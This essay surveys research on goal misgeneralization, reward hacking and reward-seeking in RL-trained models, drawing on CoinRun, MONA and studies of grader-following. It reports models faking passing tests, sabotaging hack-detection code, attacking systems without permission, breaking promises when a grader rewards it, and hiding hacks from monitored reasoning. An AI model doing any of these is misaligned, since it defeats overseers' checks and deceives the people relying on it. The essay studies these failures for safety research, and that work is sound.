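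Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward in the new situation but still behaves as if it were pursuing some goal. To judge whether it does, they compare how likely its actions would be for an agent with some goal and for a policy without one. An agent that ran into the first monster would not count, because it would have lost its skill.

An agent's score can look like partial success even if the agent isn't pursuing the intended goal. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, while an agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.5% of levels just by running into it.

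Langosco's agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. Going by the 55.5% figure, an agent that ignored the coin would have missed it in only about 0.9% of all training levels, so even a rare difference in reward can teach an agent which of two goals to pursue if training is long enough. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere.

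This remedy requires the designers to guess which goals the learner might confuse. In one of Langosco's mazes, the agent had to reach a yellow line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and the designers might have accepted either.

Another maze rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to pick up substitute goals, such as collecting keys, when those goals are achieved more often than the real one. Dense rewards speed up learning because they, too, provide more frequent success.

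They also found that the CoinRun agent's policy and its value function had learned different wrong goals. This matters for Sutskever's explanation of human efficiency, because a value function, which is a running estimate of how well things are going, can speed up learning even when it measures progress toward the wrong goal.

### Cheating, and caring about the score

The CoinRun agent lost reward by running past the coin, so it was not reward hacking, and fixing it required different levels. By contrast, the simulated bicycle that rode in circles earned plenty of reward because its designers had mistakenly rewarded the wrong behaviour, and correcting the reward would have fixed it.

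Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and does it. A model can do either without the other.

| | Doesn't reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Unintended behaviour** | A boat in a racing game spins in circles, collecting points | A model writes the expected test results into its program because it concludes that this will score well |
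| **Intended behaviour** | A model simply solves the programming task | A model solves the task properly because it expects a grader to catch cheating |

The bottom row is a problem because both models do the same thing and get the same reward, so training on that reward can't favour one over the other. They would behave differently only if the second model came to believe nobody was checking.

It also isn't always clear which behavior is unintended. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra was told it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out by itself, it used the engine in none of five attempts. A model trained to use tools might reasonably count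 them as part of its ability, so some apparent cheating may come from vague instructions, though this explains the failure to mention the engine less well.

### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether learning to cheat on programming tasks changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. They first taught a pretrained model about some ways to cheat, through documents or in its prompt. One was to end the program early with the code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to have passed. They then trained the model with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

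After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing programming exercises. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks it carried out as an agent.

The most informative result was that when the training prompt said cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewarded actions were the same, so the harm depended on what else was in the model's context when it earned the reward. The people who trained Ho's virtual dogs expected a reward to communicate a message. The language model's training seems to have depended on something similar, although the reward in a policy gradient update is only a number.

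Anthropic chose tasks that were open to cheating and told the model how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often this happens by accident. The documents may also have had effects of their own. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents discussing a model's tendency to cheat, without any examples of it, can either increase or reduce the model's cheating.

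Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models and training software. The models consistently learned to cheat, and in some tests they also behaved very badly, but this was not consistent across models and settings. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks that allowed cheating. The models went on to cheat on quite different tasks and sought reward more than before, but they didn't develop the severe misbehaviour. Cheating evidently leads to more cheating, but whether it also leads to sabotage seems to depend on details that nobody has identified.

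*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a model Anthropic's researchers later trained. Before it learned to hack rewards, it never attacked computer systems without permission. Afterwards, it did so in every one of the researchers' simulations of recent real incidents, yet ordinary alignment tests showed little sign of a problem. The researchers consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the real incidents. However, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its assessment of them, and it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

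Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models on several broader alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 training steps, or about 51,000 attempts. The effect was much weaker in the other models tested, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for those models or because newer models had less room to improve.

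*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good for users, but the reason for the change is less clear, since a model that had become better at predicting what graders catch would also cheat less.

### Siding with the grader

Researchers can tell those two kinds of model apart only by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one RL run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

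The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on different invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

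| Stage of the RL run | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty had come to depend much more on the grader. It would keep its promise 91% of the time if it believed the grader wanted honesty, so it had not simply become dishonest.

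Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into the weights because stating them in the prompt can backfire. A model may treat the statement as a test, and some models sided with the user because they expected graders to reward that.

They also looked at harmless preferences in programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. As RL went on, the models increasingly followed graders' preferences over those of users or developers. The models' choices changed comparatively little when neither party in the conflict was a grader. In a separate test, a version of GPT-OSS 120b that had learned to reward hack shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed wishes by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

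All the o3 results come from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. As a side effect, both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading the documents, probably because the documents mentioned honesty so often. These versions also had not gone through the safety training that OpenAI's released models receive.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a course, so it can't refute the o3 result, but it does suggest that RLVR doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker.

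One possible explanation is that Olmo's training was too short or too uniform. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates, and each strengthens two habits by the same amount. One habit works only on the current kind of task. The other works everywhere, like figuring out what the grader wants. With a single kind of task, both habits gain 1,000 units. With 100 kinds of task, each narrow habit gains 10 units and the general one still gains 1,000, so it can win even if it was rare at the start. (The numbers are invented.)

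In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant, and the two are related by roughly a power law. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same total computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

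This differs from the CoinRun result, where varying the coin's position worked because it broke the link between the right-hand end of the level and the reward. No amount of variety can separate the goal of doing "whatever the grader rewards" from the reward, because the two always coincide.

However, "do what the user wants" is also a general habit, and varied tasks reinforce it as much as they reinforce reward-seeking, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something else, so errors in the grader matter more than the variety of tasks.

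The same reward can also lead to different results depending on what the model does before RL begins. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, this happens because strategies that are common at the start become more common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. A developer who sees a model trying to please a grader therefore doesn't know which motive it will act on when there is no grader.

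Developers might avoid the problem by removing information about graders from the training text, but Puria (2026) describes in *Puria's Shortform* how this could go wrong. Today's models tend to follow automated graders to the letter, and knowing more about graders may help them confine this habit to situations that have one. A model that can't tell when a grader is present might take people's requests just as literally. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but it remains possible.

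### Whether better feedback helps

Richer feedback should help most with the CoinRun problem. If the learner understands language, the single sentence "the coin is what matters" distinguishes between goals that a million identical levels could not. Feedback on single steps can also show which part of a successful attempt was wrong.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use feedback on single steps to remove one motive for cheating. Their method, introduced in *MONA* (2025), is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL credits an action with the rewards that follow it later, so it can teach a model to prepare a cheat several steps in advance. MONA credits each action only with

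r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The foresight comes from the overseer's judgement instead of from the results.

In one experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns a reward if the program passes the model's own tests, which gives it an incentive to write weak tests. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two methods would credit the first step, writing the tests.

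| What the model writes first | Chance that the program passes later | Overseer's approval | Credit in ordinary RL | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 60% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| One trivial test | 100% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Ordinary RL reinforces writing the trivial test, but MONA does not as long as the overseer sees no good reason for the test, even if the overseer never works out what it was for.

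MONA reduces performance because a step that would lead to success gets no credit unless the overseer can see its value beforehand. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. An overseer with their judgement would have trained the program not to play it. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing tests that look thorough but aren't. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because they consider such cheating easier to deal with. The overseer must also give approval before seeing the results, since approval based on results would bring back the original incentive.

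Each additional signal also gives the model something else to exploit, as when models wrote empty answers to raise their scores from a step scorer. Rich feedback can even make some cheats easier. A message such as "test 3 expected 7 but got 5" helps a model find its error, but it also reveals much more than "fail" would about how to cheat, because the model could pass that test by returning 7.

Google had another version of this problem when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became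 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1) while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth, so the model mostly changed its wording. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, though the result comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

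The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, and the model's reasoning was useful mainly as evidence about them. Training on that reasoning made it less reliable as evidence. Similarly, a teacher who marks pupils down for admitting they guessed would soon hear fewer admissions and know less about what to teach next.

### What rewards do to people

People don't reliably pursue the intended goal either. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution selected people for having descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love. Teachers whose schools depend on test scores sometimes change their pupils' answers. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that serious cases occurred in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year.

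Rewards can also weaken an existing interest. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which the children already enjoyed. When the pens were available again a week or two later, without any certificate, those children spent about half as much time drawing as children who had received nothing.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such experiments in 1999. They measured how much people chose to continue with a task after the rewards stopped.

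| Reward | Effect on later free choice (d) |
|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 |
| For finishing | −0.36 |
| For doing well | −0.28 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

Tangible rewards that people expected reduced their interest in tasks they had found interesting. Dull tasks were different because people had little interest in them to lose. Other psychologists have disputed how much this effect matters outside the laboratory. Deci and colleagues argue that a reward weakens people's own reasons for doing a task when it seems meant to control them, but can strengthen those reasons when it shows them they are good at the task.

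That resembles the finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the same rewarded cheating did less harm when the instructions allowed it. The o3 versions whose honesty came to depend on the grader also look loosely similar, but the late o3 version still finished its tasks, whereas a child who stops drawing has lost interest. For both learners, a good score during training is weak evidence of how they will behave when the rewards stop.

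### Human-like rewards and rewards from the world

Marblestone suspects that people's evolved rewards help them learn quickly. If so, copying those rewards might seem to solve both slow learning and bad behavior in AI. An AI rewarded by people's happiness could learn from it constantly, and it would have an incentive to behave well when nobody was grading it.

Byrnes has worked on this idea for years and thinks nobody yet knows how to write such a reward. Part of the difficulty is that a child has to learn what it means for a friend to be disappointed, and each brain stores this concept in its own way, so the genome can't simply attach a penalty to it. Innate circuits would have to detect the friend's disappointment indirectly, perhaps from a facial expression or tone of voice, and still respond when the child only imagines it. How they do this is an open question in neuroscience.

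Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action rather than from a person's judgement of it beforehand. For example, a cake recipe would be rated by people who have eaten the cake, not by people who have only read the recipe. Grounded rewards make it harder for a model to succeed with answers that are merely persuasive. They also let the model discover things its overseers would have rejected, a benefit that is lost under MONA.

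Silver and Sutton expect some rewards to be wrong and want to use people's reactions to correct them. If an agent made too many paperclips, signs of concern from people would change its reward function before the paperclips used up the planet's resources. Correcting rewards this way is more realistic than hoping for a perfect reward at the start, and it resembles how people adjust rules and incentives that turn out badly.

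In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for people's satisfaction has a reason to produce the signs of satisfaction by any means, including deception and pressure. A fitness assistant could earn reward by giving good advice or by persuading its user to report feeling better. People can correct an agent while it is too weak to interfere, but an agent that could predict the correction would gain by keeping them from noticing anything worrying.

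The objection is strongest for agents that plan far ahead and can influence how people measure their success. There is already a good case for grounded rewards when a program searches for stronger materials and learns from laboratory tests, because it can't change the load at which a given sample breaks. But an assistant that talks to its user every day can influence the same person who judges its success.

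Byrnes thinks human social instincts must contain at least part of a solution, since most people are kind to some extent even when they don't benefit from it. But those instincts evolved along with the brain they work in. Booth's experiments suggest that a reward that suits one learner may not suit another, so even an exact copy of the human reward function might not make a language model kind.
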